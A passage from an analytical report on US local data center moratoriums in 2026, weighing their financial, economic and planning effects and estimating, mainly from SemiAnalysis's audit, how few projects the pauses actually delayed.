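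Interconnected warns that four large technology companies may have to borrow more or for longer if the pauses delay revenue from their new data centers. The companies had issued almost $200 billion of bonds by early August, mostly to build more data centers, and they need that revenue to repay the debt.

Some residents oppose data centers partly because they think AI companies are already overextended. Sarah Babbs, an activist from Saline, Michigan, worried that a financial crash could leave her community with abandoned buildings and unpaid costs for expanding the grid. Interconnected replies that opponents like Babbs could help cause the crash they fear. Pauses could do this only if they delayed a substantial share of construction, which they had not done by October. A local government can also address the risk of abandoned sites more directly by requiring a decommissioning fund, as Saline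 Township's settlement did.

The broadest objection is that pauses will slow AI and the economy. In *Expect more data center moratoriums*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Schrager (2026) makes this case and suggests that AI may soon be able to improve itself, which could transform the economy. Morgan Stanley thought a national moratorium would weaken the US in its competition with China. Both arguments concern total construction nationwide. A pause in Northville or Griffin, where nobody had proposed a data center, has almost no effect on that total, but hundreds of pauses together might reduce it.

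Supporters reply that governments need time to write rules, and one told NationofChange that state and local pauses create "breathing room" to do so before the industry outgrows officials' ability to manage it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part, and it cites Coweta County's pause as a strong example. The county later approved Project Sail, so a pause that meets AI Now's standard does not necessarily stop a project.

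Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause is useful only if officials use the time to gather data, make information public and work with residents and companies. By that test, Roswell's research report and the New Orleans working group were good uses of a pause, although the working group included no residents.

Local governments that pause now need less time for basic research than those that acted in January. Jackson and Bernard list 17 public guides and model rules, and several of them date from the spring of 2026. In May, for example, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published advice on recognizing a data center application when the developer does not call it one. Warning signs include:

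- a vague description such as "light industrial" or "technology park"
- an applicant that is a limited liability company
- a large site with high electricity and water use
- early contact with economic development agencies

With this kind of help, a town should be able to draft rules faster, but it would still need time for hearings and votes, which caused much of the delay in Roswell and DeKalb County.

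### How many projects the pauses delayed

SemiAnalysis checked data center projects individually and found that local pauses had affected very few. In October, it estimated that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with moratoriums, but that only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, was likely to be delayed. Its September estimate was 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the October estimate excludes the Texas permit freeze.

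According to Barkin and colleagues, most of the other projects were already exempt or did not need the affected approval until after the pause ended. So exemptions for projects that already had approval, like those in Madison and LaGrange, protected much of the industry's current work.

Many pauses also covered places where nobody was close to building. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and no projects beyond an early stage. They also estimated that Maine, which nearly adopted a statewide moratorium, had less than 5 MW planned.

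The audit is good evidence about projects due in 2026 and 2027, but weaker evidence about later ones. Developers can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add about 62 gigawatts in 2028, and construction has not started on most of it. The audit also cannot count projects that developers never proposed because of a town's moratorium. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in defending its forecasts, though its customers would soon notice if delays made them wrong.

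Estimates that cover all kinds of opposition are higher. Data Center Watch tracks blocked and delayed projects, and the headlines it lists from September put the value of disrupted data centers at $68 billion. That is less than half the announced cost of the single campus that Independence, Missouri, approved. Developers' announced costs are unreliable, because many early projects have no financing or equipment.

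Other forms of opposition can delay a large project more than a moratorium does. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. The campus was to run on its own gas plants. State regulators questioned the plants' emissions and received about 7,155 comments, so they postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing.

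Oracle switched to fuel cells, which produce far less pollution but still need gas. The state land office proved a bigger obstacle because it had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators opened a longer review in May. Organized opponents slowed each step, but the project also depended on a new pipeline and difficult permits, so even here they did not cause the whole delay.

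In Minneapolis, a developer backed out of buying a former newspaper printing plant next to apartment buildings after a public backlash, MPR News reports. The city also had a moratorium with some downtown exceptions, so it is hard to say how much the backlash and the moratorium each influenced the developer. The cause is clearer in New Orleans, where MS Solar Grid Data blamed the council's motions for its withdrawal.

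Power shortages and construction problems would have delayed many data centers anyway. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cited research by the firm Sightline that identified power as a continuing constraint. Even so, a record of nearly six gigawatts of capacity had opened in 2025. By October, 40 campuses alone had more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction and due to open in 2027, according to *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

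Little evidence shows how many projects moved because of a pause. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, argues in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that investment relocates when a community refuses a data center. It cites the $785 billion that large technology companies plan to spend, but that figure does not show that any particular project moved.

If projects do move, some could end up in places with weaker rules on noise and water. One possible example is MS Solar Grid Data's project in New Orleans, which the company said it would build in another parish, but it is unclear whether it has. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months for data centers that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites. That could mean developers found other sites, or that the pauses had stopped very little.
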